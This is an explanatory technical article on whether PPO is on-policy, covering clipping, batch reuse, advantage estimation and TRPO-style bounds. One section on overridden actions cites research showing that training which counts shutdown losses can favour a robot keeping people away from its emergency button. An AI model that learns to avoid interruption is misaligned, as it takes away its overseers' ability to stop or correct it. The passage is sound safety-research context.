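# How far PPO is an on-policy algorithm: clipped updates, repeated use of rollouts, and overridden actions

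## On-policy learning and the two questions about PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it improves a decision-making program by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO runs the current version of the program to collect a batch of experience, adjusts the program many times using that batch, then discards it and collects another. Reference works class PPO as "on-policy", which roughly means that it learns from its own current behaviour. The label is imprecise because most of the adjustments use data from an earlier version of the program, and because people use "on-policy" for two different properties, only one of which concerns where the data came from.

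### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charging dock just past C. The *state* is the robot's situation, here the cell it occupies. The *actions* are moving left and moving right. Each move gives a *reward* of −1, except the move into the dock, which gives 10 and ends the attempt. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In PPO the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, usually written θ. Under its current policy, the robot moves right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2 in every cell.

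Running the policy produces a *rollout*, a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. For example, the agent might move right from B, left from C, right from B again, then right from C into the dock. The *return* is the total reward from a given step onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start of this rollout is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58.

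OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, defines the quantities that most algorithms estimate. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the policy picks that first action too. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose that partway through training, the estimated action values in cell C are 10 for going right and 4 for going left. The state value is their average under the policy, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the advantage is 1.2 for going right and −4.8 for going left.

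Nobody hands the algorithm these values. PPO therefore trains a *critic*, a network that predicts V(s), and compares its prediction with what happened next in the rollout. In the simplest version, for a stretch of rollout that ends at time T, the advantage estimate is

$$\hat A_t = \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\Big) + \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T) - V(s_t).$$

### Why the policy gradient needs the policy's own actions

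PPO belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which shift θ in whatever direction raises the expected return J. Leaving discounting aside, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The term ∇ log π is the change in parameters that makes the recorded action more likely. The advantage scales that change and sets its sign, so good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. The expectation in front, with subscript π_θ, is an average over rollouts of the current policy.

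That subscript comes from the derivation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The expected return is a sum over every possible rollout of its probability P times its return. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so differentiating gives a sum of ∇P times return. Since ∇P equals P times ∇ log P, the probability reappears as a weight, and a sum with those weights is an average over rollouts that the current policy generates. The corridor's physics affects P but doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of ∇ log P. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the learner can therefore improve while treating the world as an unknown source of samples. Replacing the raw return with the advantage leaves the average unchanged and makes estimates of it less noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the theorem to Williams in 1992 and, independently, to Sutton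 and colleagues.

Data from a different policy can make the gradient estimate wrong, even in sign. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is p, the probability of going right in cell C, and the robot's current policy has p = 0.8. The average value is 10p + 4(1 − p), so the correct gradient is 6. With plain action values, each rightward sample contributes 10/0.8 = 12.5 to the estimate and each leftward sample contributes −4/0.2 = −20. The current policy produces these samples in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate averages 10 − 4 = 6. If the batch instead comes from an older policy that went each way half the time, the estimate becomes 6.25 − 10 = −3.75, and the update pushes the robot away from its dock. With advantages in place of action values, the old batch gives 12.75, which has the right sign but is more than twice the correct gradient.

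Reweighting can correct the mismatch in a single cell. If each sample is weighted by its action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, the answer returns to 6. PPO uses this *probability ratio*, along with a clipping rule that limits what each sample can contribute. It needs some such correction because, after one gradient step, the data no longer come from the current policy. Schulman and colleagues say that taking several steps on the same data with the plain formula is "not well-justified" and that it often produced destructively large updates.

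### Sarsa and Q-learning

Two older algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, show the other thing that "on-policy" can mean. In their basic form both keep a table of action values, mostly take the action with the highest entry, and sometimes move at random to explore. After each step they shift one entry part of the way towards a target. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, presents them, the two targets, written y here, differ in a single term:

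$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the robot actually takes there. The update replaces Q(s, a) with (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η y, where the learning rate η is the fraction of the gap between Q(s, a) and y that one update closes. Sarsa is named after the five items s, a, r, s′, a′.

Suppose the robot goes right from B, loses 1 point, arrives in C and then goes left. The entry for going right from B is 5, the entries for C are 10 and 4 as before, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. Sarsa's target uses the leftward move, which gives −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and lowers the entry from 5 to 3.8. Q-learning's target uses the better move, which the robot did not make, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the same experience raises the entry from 5 to 6.5.

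Over many visits, the robot moves left one time in five, and Sarsa's target averages 6.92. This is the value of reaching C if the robot keeps wasting a fifth of its moves, while Q-learning's target of 8 is the value if it acts optimally from then on. If exploration fades over training, the gap closes, and under standard conditions both algorithms converge to the optimal values.

The difference affects behaviour while the learner is still exploring. In a standard teaching example, the shortest route to a goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 100, and the learner moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning settles on the route along the edge, which would be optimal without the random moves, but those moves keep sending the learner over the cliff. Sarsa settles on a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward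 during training.

Q-learning can learn from old logs or data from earlier versions of the policy, because its target doesn't use the robot's next action. However, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that on-policy methods are usually more stable with neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example of off-policy instability, Baird's counterexample, which has seven states and only zero rewards, so every true value is zero. The data come from a policy that picks one action six times in seven, while the policy being evaluated always picks the other. An ordinary value-learning rule that bootstraps, building each estimate on other estimates, then makes the parameters grow without bound. PPO is appealing because it is meant to keep much of the stability of on-policy learning while using each batch for more than one update.

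### Two senses of "on-policy"

*Reinforcement Learning* classifies methods by what selects the actions (the *data sense*): the current policy in an on-policy method, and anything, including a human demonstrator, in an off-policy one. *Learning to Play* classifies them by whether the update depends on the next action, that is, by whose future behaviour the learning target assumes (the *target sense*). A method can be on-policy in one sense and off-policy in the other. This is easy to miss because Sarsa is on-policy in both senses and Q-learning from old logs is off-policy in both.

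An algorithm can be on-policy in its data but not in its target, or the reverse. Q-learning that runs live and stores nothing uses only fresh data from its latest policy, yet its target still assumes the best action will be taken at every later step. Expected Sarsa can learn from a long-discarded policy's data while its target follows the current policy. If an old transition went right from B, earned −1 and arrived in C, Expected Sarsa averages the action values in C using the current policy's probabilities, which gives 8.8. The target is then −1 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 6.92, the same figure Sarsa reaches on average from fresh data. The transition's age does no harm because the entry for going right from B estimates what follows that move, whichever policy chose it.

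In the data sense, PPO strictly qualifies as on-policy only for the first gradient step on each batch. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* states that "PPO is an on-policy algorithm", but the default settings on the same page allow up to 80 gradient steps on a batch of 4,000 time steps. In the target sense, PPO looks much more like Sarsa. Its advantage estimate combines the rewards that followed in the rollout with the critic's prediction of later rewards under the policy's ordinary behaviour, and takes no maximum over actions. Strictly, that behaviour is that of the policy that gathered the batch, which lags slightly behind the one being trained.

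### When the robot does not do what its policy chose

So far the robot has always carried out the action that its policy drew. In practice, a human supervisor, a safety filter or a broken motor may replace that action with another, which is called an *override*. The *sampled action* is the one the policy drew, and the *executed action* is the one that took effect. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds to the standard mathematical model a function that gives the probability of each executed action for a given policy and state. If a supervisor turns the robot back half the times its policy draws "right" in C, the policy still draws "right" with probability 0.8, but the robot goes right only 40% of the time. The *behaviour policy*, the one that produced the data, includes the supervisor.

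Sarsa can be read in two ways when a supervisor overrides actions. Suppose the policy chooses "right" in C and the supervisor sends the robot left. Langlois and Everitt's Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so its target for the move that led into C is 2.6. Their Virtual Sarsa samples the next action again from the policy, and if it samples "right" again, the target is 8, the same as without a supervisor. Both can reasonably be called on-policy, but only Empirical Sarsa takes the override into account. Langlois and Everitt therefore reject the idea that the on-policy label predicts how a learner responds to overrides.

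An algorithm's response to overridden actions matters because people will sometimes need to stop or correct a machine that is still learning. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, give the example of a robot with a red emergency button. If a shutdown reduces the robot's reward, and training takes that loss into account, training can favour policies that keep people away from the button. Ignoring overrides would be safer there. The usual goal is a *safely interruptible* learner, one that does not learn from interruptions in training to seek or avoid them. By contrast, a robot that can wreck its own motors should learn that its later actions will then fail, and a learner that assumes its actions are always carried out will miss this. Langlois and Everitt describe a further difficulty with corrections during training, using a self-driving car whose supervisor keeps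 it on the road in training but will be absent in deployment. A policy that relies on those corrections is dangerous. Neither ignoring overrides nor learning from them is right in every case, so a designer needs to know which an algorithm does.

Two questions about PPO remain. The first is how far its repeated updates move the policy from the one that gathered the data, and whether clipping keeps that distance small. The second is whether PPO learns to allow for overrides in a rollout, as Sarsa does when it uses executed actions, or learns as if they would never happen, as Q-learning does. Leike and colleagues group policy gradient methods with Sarsa, which suggests that PPO would allow for overrides. But a PPO rollout can store either the sampled action or the executed one, while the rewards always come from the executed action.

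## How PPO reuses a batch and what clipping does

PPO trains on the same data throughout each iteration, so its policy gradually moves away from the one that collected the data. This gap closes when the next iteration begins with new data from the updated policy.

### One iteration

PPO starts each iteration by running its current policy, often in several copies of the environment at once. This policy is called the *old policy*, or π_old, for the rest of the iteration. At each time step, PPO stores the state, the action, the reward, the critic's prediction and the action's log probability under π_old. It stops after a fixed number of steps, even if an episode is unfinished. In that case, it uses the critic's prediction for the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed. PPO then computes an advantage estimate for every stored step.

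PPO shuffles the batch, splits it into *minibatches* and takes one gradient step on each. A full pass over the batch is an *epoch*. After K epochs, each sample has contributed to exactly K gradient steps. PPO then discards the batch and collects the next one with the updated policy. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a guide to reproducing OpenAI's code, lists a common mistake of drawing each minibatch at random from the whole batch, so that some samples may never be used.

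In their main robot-control tests, Schulman and colleagues used batches of 2,048 time steps, minibatches of 64 and 10 epochs, which gives 32 gradient steps per epoch and 320 per batch. The new and old policies are identical only at the first of these 320 steps, so every sample has a probability ratio of 1 only at that step. The samples in the second minibatch have not been used yet, but the policy has already changed by then. A run of a million time steps has about 488 batches and 156,000 gradient steps.

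The amount of reuse varies a lot between applications. For Atari games, the same paper used 1,024 samples, minibatches of 256 and 3 epochs, which gives 12 steps per batch. A short test command in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for training language models, sets one epoch and one minibatch, so each batch gets a single gradient step and clipping has no effect. Because PPO can take several steps on one batch, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) calls it on-policy only in a "loose sense".

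To test the code, the ICLR Blog Track recommends checking that every ratio is 1 on the first minibatch of the first epoch. Any other value means the code has not correctly recomputed the probabilities it used to collect the data.

### Estimating the advantages

The advantage formula in the introduction added up all the rewards to the end of the rollout. PPO normally uses a more flexible version, *generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed two years before PPO appeared. It starts from the critic's one-step error,

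$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when a step turned out better than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of the errors from that step to the end of the stretch:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors lose weight. The formula comes from a weighted average of estimates. The first estimate uses one real reward before switching to the critic, the second uses two, and so on, with each estimate weighted λ times as much as the one before. Most terms in the average cancel, leaving the sum above.

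The corridor rollout from the introduction (right from B, left from C, right from B, right from C into the dock) shows what λ does. If the critic predicts 5 for B and 8.8 for C, and γ = 0.9, the four one-step errors are 1.92, −5.3, 1.92 and 1.2. With λ = 0, the first move has an advantage of 1.92. With λ = 1, its advantage is 1.92 − 4.77 + 1.56 + 0.87 = −0.42, which is the return of 4.58 minus the critic's prediction of 5. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, it is −0.46.

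So a move that the critic rates highly gets a negative advantage because the robot happened to move back afterwards. With λ = 1, the gradient is noisy, but such accidents average out over many rollouts and the gradient is unbiased however poor the critic is. With λ = 0, the later accident has no effect, but any error in the critic directly affects the gradient. In the 2015 experiments, λ worked best between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker.

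PPO also uses the advantage estimates to train the critic. The target for each state is the critic's stored prediction plus the advantage estimate, so the target for the first visit to B is 5 − 0.46 = 4.54. PPO adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target.

### The clipped objective

Write ρ for the probability ratio π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s). PPO computes it by subtracting the stored log-probability from the current one and taking the exponential, so it needs no copy of the old network. The simplest objective that uses the ratio is the average over the batch of

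$$\rho_t(\theta)\, \hat A_t .$$

This is a *surrogate objective*, which PPO can maximize on a fixed batch in place of the true expected return. Its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the old policy, but it becomes much less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. For example, if a state was sampled only once and the action taken has a positive estimated advantage, the surrogate keeps rising until that action has probability 1, however noisy the estimate is.

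PPO therefore replaces each term with

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\Big).$$

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With the usual ε = 0.2, the *clip range* runs from 0.8 to 1.2. There are four cases outside this range, shown here for advantages of +1 and −1.

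| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect of the sample's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, a good action has already become 30% more likely. The smaller term is the constant 1.2, so the gradient is zero. In the last row, a bad action has already become 30% less likely, and the gradient is again zero. In the two middle rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the sample keeps its full gradient. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) write the whole rule as one condition: a sample contributes to the gradient if |ρ − 1| ≤ ε or (ρ − 1)Â ≤ 0.

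The middle rows depend on taking the minimum. Without it, a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.7 would have that ratio clipped to the constant 0.8, so its own sample would provide no gradient to raise its probability again. This can easily happen because the gradient from one sample changes the probabilities of actions in many others. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

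According to the ICLR Blog Track, OpenAI's code normalizes the advantages within each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This can change which limit applies to a sample. An advantage of +0.1 becomes negative in a minibatch whose mean is +0.3, so the sample's limit switches from 1.2 to 0.8, and the shuffle for the next epoch may switch it back. This seems fairly harmless in practice, as Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing per minibatch had little effect on performance.

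### Several steps in one state

Once a sample's probability ratio has moved past the clip range in the direction its advantage favors, clipping sets that sample's policy gradient to zero. Updates from other samples can still move the ratio further, and clipping does not pull it back into the range.

Suppose the robot can also wait, and in some state its policy goes left with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and goes right with probability 0.2. The policy is a *softmax*, so each action has a score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The batch has two samples from this state: going right, with an advantage of +1, and going left, with an advantage of −1. Each gradient step adds 0.1 times the summed gradient to the scores.

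For a sample of action a, the gradient with respect to a's own score is ρÂ(1 − π(a)), and with respect to the score of any other action b it is −ρÂπ(b). At the first step, the sample for going right contributes −0.5 to the score for left, −0.3 to waiting and +0.8 to right. The sample for going left contributes −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The total is −1, 0 and +1, so the score for left falls by 0.1 and the score for right rises by 0.1. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

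| Step | P(left) | P(wait) | P(right) | Ratio for left | Ratio for right | Samples that contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.93 | 1.14 | Both |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.313 | 0.259 | 0.86 | 1.29 | Both |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.323 | 0.266 | 0.82 | 1.33 | Left only |
| 4 | 0.393 | 0.334 | 0.273 | 0.79 | 1.37 | Left only |
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.334 | 0.273 | 0.79 | 1.37 | Neither |

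In step 2, the ratio for right rises from 1.14, which is inside the range, to 1.29. PPO checks the ratio before each step, so a single step can take it well past the limit. In steps 3 and 4, the sample for going right contributes no gradient, but its ratio keeps rising because the sample for going left is still lowering the probability of left, which raises the probability of the other two actions, including right. By step 5 both samples have zero gradient and the policy stops changing. The probability of going right is now 0.273, compared with 0.24 at a ratio of 1.2.

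Wang and colleagues show that, in general, a clipped ratio moves further outside the range if a small step along the batch's overall gradient changes the ratio in the direction the sample's advantage favours. Over a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the task. The other samples in the batch can also push a clipped ratio back towards the range, but they are not guaranteed to.

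Real training also changes the policy in ways that the two-sample example leaves out. PPO usually uses the Adam optimizer, which moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, so the policy would have kept moving at step 5 even with both gradients at zero. Many versions add a bonus for random behaviour, which applies to every state, including those whose samples have reached the limit. In OpenAI's Atari code, the policy and the critic share most of their network, so training the critic changes the policy too.

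Tan and colleagues point out that the clipped objective therefore doesn't define a formal *trust region*, a set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate objective to be reliable. The policy can move arbitrarily far outside the range in which samples still contribute to the update.

Two proposed changes add the missing pull. The *rollback* of Wang and colleagues replaces the flat part of the objective with a slope in the opposite direction, so a sample whose ratio has gone too far pushes it back. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, drop clipping altogether and use

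$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}\,(\rho_t - 1)^2 .$$

With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, this curve peaks at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.3 its slope is −0.5, whereas PPO's is zero. Both remedies keep ε as the intended limit, but neither is part of standard PPO.

### What reuse leaves uncorrected

Even when every ratio is inside the clip range, the surrogate differs from the true objective because the ratio adjusts only for the change in how likely the policy is to choose the recorded action in the recorded state.

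PPO doesn't adjust for how often the new policy would reach each sampled state. Suppose every action on a ten-step path has become 1.1 times as likely, which is within the clipping range. The whole path is then 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, times as likely, but PPO gives the last sample on it a weight of 1.1. Multiplying all the ratios along the path would correct this exactly, but the product is very noisy. With ten ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, it can be anywhere from 0.11 to 6.2. PPO uses the less noisy single-step ratio and relies on the policy not moving far to limit the error.

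The advantages are also out of date. PPO computes them once, from rewards that the old policy earned, so they reflect what happens when the old policy chooses the later actions. In the introduction, going right from B was worth 6.92 because the robot went right from C 80% of the time. If training raises that to 90%, the value of C rises from 8.8 to 9.4 and going right from B is worth 7.46, but its stored advantage stays the same. The ratio can't correct this because it only compares how likely the new and old policies are to go right from B, and the policy improved in C.

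Schulman and colleagues warned in 2015 that updating the critic before computing advantages would add bias. In an extreme case, the critic fits the batch so closely that every one-step error is zero, which makes all the advantages and the policy gradient zero too. PPO avoids this by storing its advantages before it updates the critic, but they then go stale. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that recomputing them on each pass over the data helps, even though this updates only the critic's contribution to each estimate and the rewards still come from the old policy's behaviour.

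The critic also lags behind the policy. PPO calculates the critic's targets once per batch and reuses them in every epoch, as the pseudocode in Xie and colleagues shows. While the policy improves, the critic is still learning to predict the old policy's returns. The ratios return to 1 at the start of each new batch, but the critic's lag carries over, because the critic that evaluates the new batch was trained on the previous policy's returns.

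### Limiting the distance directly

Clipping looks at one recorded action at a time. Other controls measure how far the whole policy has moved, usually with the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)},$$

averaged over the states in the batch. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. In the three-action example it is 0.003 after the first step, 0.013 after the second and 0.026 after the fourth.

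The 2017 paper included a second version of PPO that uses this measure as a penalty. It drops clipping and maximizes the average of

$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta).$$

The penalty has zero slope at the old policy, so it doesn't affect the first step. As the policy moves away, the penalty pulls every action's probability back toward its old value, including the probabilities of actions that the batch never sampled. β is hard to choose because a value that suits one task, or one stage of training, may not suit another. Schulman and colleagues adjust it after each batch. If the divergence ends up more than 1.5 times its target, β doubles, and if it ends up below the target divided by 1.5, β halves. With a target of 0.01, for example, a divergence of 0.02 doubles β for the next batch, but the oversized update is not undone. Clipping scored higher than the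 penalty in their comparison, and OpenAI describes clipping as the main version it uses.

Early stopping is a coarser control used alongside clipping. It skips the remaining gradient steps on a batch once the estimated divergence passes a threshold. OpenAI's tutorial code does this with a target of 0.01, so its 80 policy steps per batch are a maximum. The code in the ICLR Blog Track post includes early stopping but leaves it off by default, because OpenAI's original code had no such check. The post reports that the estimated divergence generally stays below 0.02, and treats much higher values as a sign of a bug.

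These programs estimate the divergence from the recorded actions alone. The simplest estimator averages −log ρ. After two steps of the three-action example, the ratios of 1.29 and 0.86 give an average of −0.05, but a true divergence can't be negative. The guide recommends averaging (ρ − 1) − log ρ instead, which is never negative and is less noisy. Here it gives 0.024, while the true value is 0.013. Two samples are far too few for either estimate to be accurate, but even a minibatch of 64 usually has only one action from each state.

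*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, from the widely used open-source library Stable-Baselines3, uses the second estimator. If the user sets a target, training on the batch stops when the estimate for a minibatch exceeds 1.5 times that target. With a target of 0.01, the three-action example would stop after step 2, before the sample for going left could push the other ratio further. The ratio for going right would still finish at 1.29, because the check does not undo the step that took the estimate over the threshold.

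By default, however, the library sets no target, although its documentation says that clipping "is not enough to prevent large update". The other defaults closely follow the 2017 robot-control settings:

| Setting | Default in Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|
| Time steps per environment copy | 2,048 |
| Minibatch size | 64 |
| Epochs | 10 |
| Clip range | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
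| λ in advantage estimation | 0.95 |
| Limit on KL divergence | None |

The batch grows with the number of environment copies, but the minibatch size stays fixed. With one copy, PPO takes 320 gradient steps per batch. With eight copies and the same settings, the batch holds 16,384 samples, and PPO takes 2,560 steps at the same learning rate before collecting new data.

Stable-Baselines3 also logs a "clip fraction", which is the share of samples whose ratio is more than ε away from 1, whatever the sign of their advantage. Users often read it as the share of samples that clipping has removed from the gradient, but all four rows of the earlier table would count, including the two whose samples still have their full gradient.

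## What theory guarantees when a batch is reused

PPO reuses a batch on the assumption that data from the old policy can show whether a slightly different policy would do better. This is true if the change is small enough, and a theorem from 2015 gives a limit on how large it can be. At the discount factors PPO normally uses, that limit is far below the changes PPO makes, so the theorem shows why reuse can work but doesn't guarantee that any particular PPO update is an improvement.

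### From an exact identity to the surrogate

In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford published an identity that compares the expected returns J of two policies exactly:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The difference between the new and old policies' expected returns equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages over rollouts of the new policy. Each advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s) on average, where V is the old policy's state value. In the discounted sum, every state value after the first cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the starting state, which on average is the difference between the two expected returns.

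PPO can't use the identity directly, because it would need fresh rollouts from every candidate policy. Grouping the sum by state shows where the difficulty is:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

Here d_new(s) is the expected number of visits the new policy makes to state s, with later visits discounted. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced PPO's predecessor TRPO, replaced d_new with d_old, the same quantity for the old policy, which can be estimated from a batch that policy collected. The result, written L below, is the surrogate objective from the previous section up to a constant and a scale factor, because averaging ρA over the old policy's actions gives the same inner sum.

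A small example shows the effect of the swap. Suppose a robot earns an undiscounted reward of 1 if it turns right at two junctions in a row, and a wrong turn ends the attempt with no reward. The old policy turns right half the time at each junction, so its expected return is 0.25. The advantages are ±0.25 at the first junction and ±0.5 at the second.

Now let the new policy turn right with probability 0.6 at both junctions. Its expected advantage is 0.05 at the first and 0.1 at the second. It reaches the second junction 60% of the time, so the identity gives 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.36, which is the correct return. The surrogate uses the old policy's 50% chance of reaching the second junction and gives 0.35. The error of 0.01 is the product of the two changes of 0.1, so halving both changes would cut it to a quarter. Because the error grows with the square of the change, the surrogate and the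 true return have the same gradient at the old policy.

### How large a step the TRPO bound allows

A matching gradient gives the right direction but no step size. Kakade and Langford had bounded the error only for policies that mix the old policy with another one. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies, using the *total variation* between them. In a given state, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, and it runs from 0 to 1. If α is the largest total variation in any state, and ξ is the largest advantage in absolute value, then

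$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\,\xi\,\gamma\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One of the two proofs pairs the old and new policies' random draws so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α in every state. The probability that they agree on every action for t steps is then at least (1 − α)^t, and they can be in different states only if they have disagreed. The new policy's expected advantage in any state is at most 2αξ in size, because the old policy's own expected advantage is zero and at most a share α of the probability has moved. Being in different states therefore changes the expected advantage by at most 4αξ per step. Weighting this difference by the probability of an earlier disagreement and summing over time, with discounting, gives the penalty.

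With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, a total variation of α can raise the expected advantage in each state by at most 2α. The discounted number of steps is 100, so the surrogate can gain at most 200α, while the penalty is 39,600α².

| Largest total variation α | Largest possible surrogate gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 396 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3.96 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.1 the bound is useless because it allows for a loss of at least 376, while the identity already limits any change in return to 100 when every advantage is between −1 and 1. The bound can guarantee an improvement only when α is below about 0.005, which in a state with two equally likely actions means moving a probability from 0.5 to no more than about 0.505. The largest improvement it can guarantee is about 0.25, at α = 0.0025. A smaller ξ doesn't help, since it shrinks the gain and the penalty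 by the same factor. A smaller γ does help, and at γ = 0.9 the threshold for α rises to about 0.056.

For comparison, in the three-action example of the previous section, total variation is already 0.035 after one gradient step and 0.107 after four.

The bound is loose partly because a simplification at the end of the proof replaces the probability that the policies have disagreed by step t with αt, which exceeds 1 after ten steps when α = 0.1. Without the simplification, the penalty falls from 396 to 36, which is still more than the possible gain of 20, and the threshold for α rises only to about 0.01. The rest of the looseness arises because the bound must hold in every environment, including ones where a single unusual action ruins everything that follows. Because the bound is so loose, an update's failure to meet the guarantee is weak evidence that the update is harmful.

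Schulman and colleagues wrote that with the theoretical penalty "the step sizes would be very small". TRPO drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate subject to a cap on the KL divergence. KL can replace total variation because of Pinsker's inequality, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states as TV² ≤ KL/2. TRPO caps the average divergence over visited states because checking the maximum over all states is impractical. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later supplied a bound that uses average divergence, so TRPO's cap limits how much one update can reduce performance. This is a weaker guarantee than steady improvement, and PPO doesn't solve TRPO's capped problem.

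### What the clipped objective is a lower bound on

PPO's clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, because each sample contributes the smaller of its clipped and unclipped terms. People sometimes call it a pessimistic bound, which can sound like a safety guarantee. But the unclipped surrogate can itself exceed the true return, and clipping does not correct this.

In the two-junction example, suppose the new policy turns right with probability 0.41 at the first junction and 0.6 at the second. The four probability ratios are 0.82, 1.18, 1.2 and 0.8, all inside the usual clip range, so the clipped and unclipped objectives are equal, and both rise by 0.005. The true return falls from 0.25 to 0.246, because the robot now reaches the second junction less often, while the surrogate still weights that junction by the old visit rate. PPO wouldn't produce this policy here, because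 its gradient would raise both probabilities. The example shows only that the return can fall when the clipped objective rises, even with every ratio in range.

### Two negative results about clipping

Wang and colleagues proved two theorems that count against the idea that clipping might still help indirectly, by keeping the policy close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be accurate.

One is the condition from the previous section under which a small step along the batch's overall gradient drives a clipped ratio ρ further out. In symbols, it is

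$$\big\langle \nabla \hat L^{\text{clip}},\, \nabla \rho \big\rangle\, \hat A > 0.$$

The result follows because the inner product is the rate at which ρ changes along that step. In the three-action example, after the second step, the sample for going right had a ratio of 1.29 and contributed no gradient. The gradient from the sample for going left has an inner product of about 0.38 with the gradient of that ratio. A step of 0.1 should therefore add about 0.04 to the ratio, which did rise to 1.33.

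The other theorem shows that the KL divergence in a state has no upper limit, even if the recorded action's ratio stays inside the clip range. Suppose the old probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first action. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.49999 and 0.00001, the recorded action's ratio is exactly 1, as if the policy had not changed. Yet the KL divergence is about 1.8, more than a hundred times the 0.01 that OpenAI's tutorial code uses as a target. The divergence grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero.

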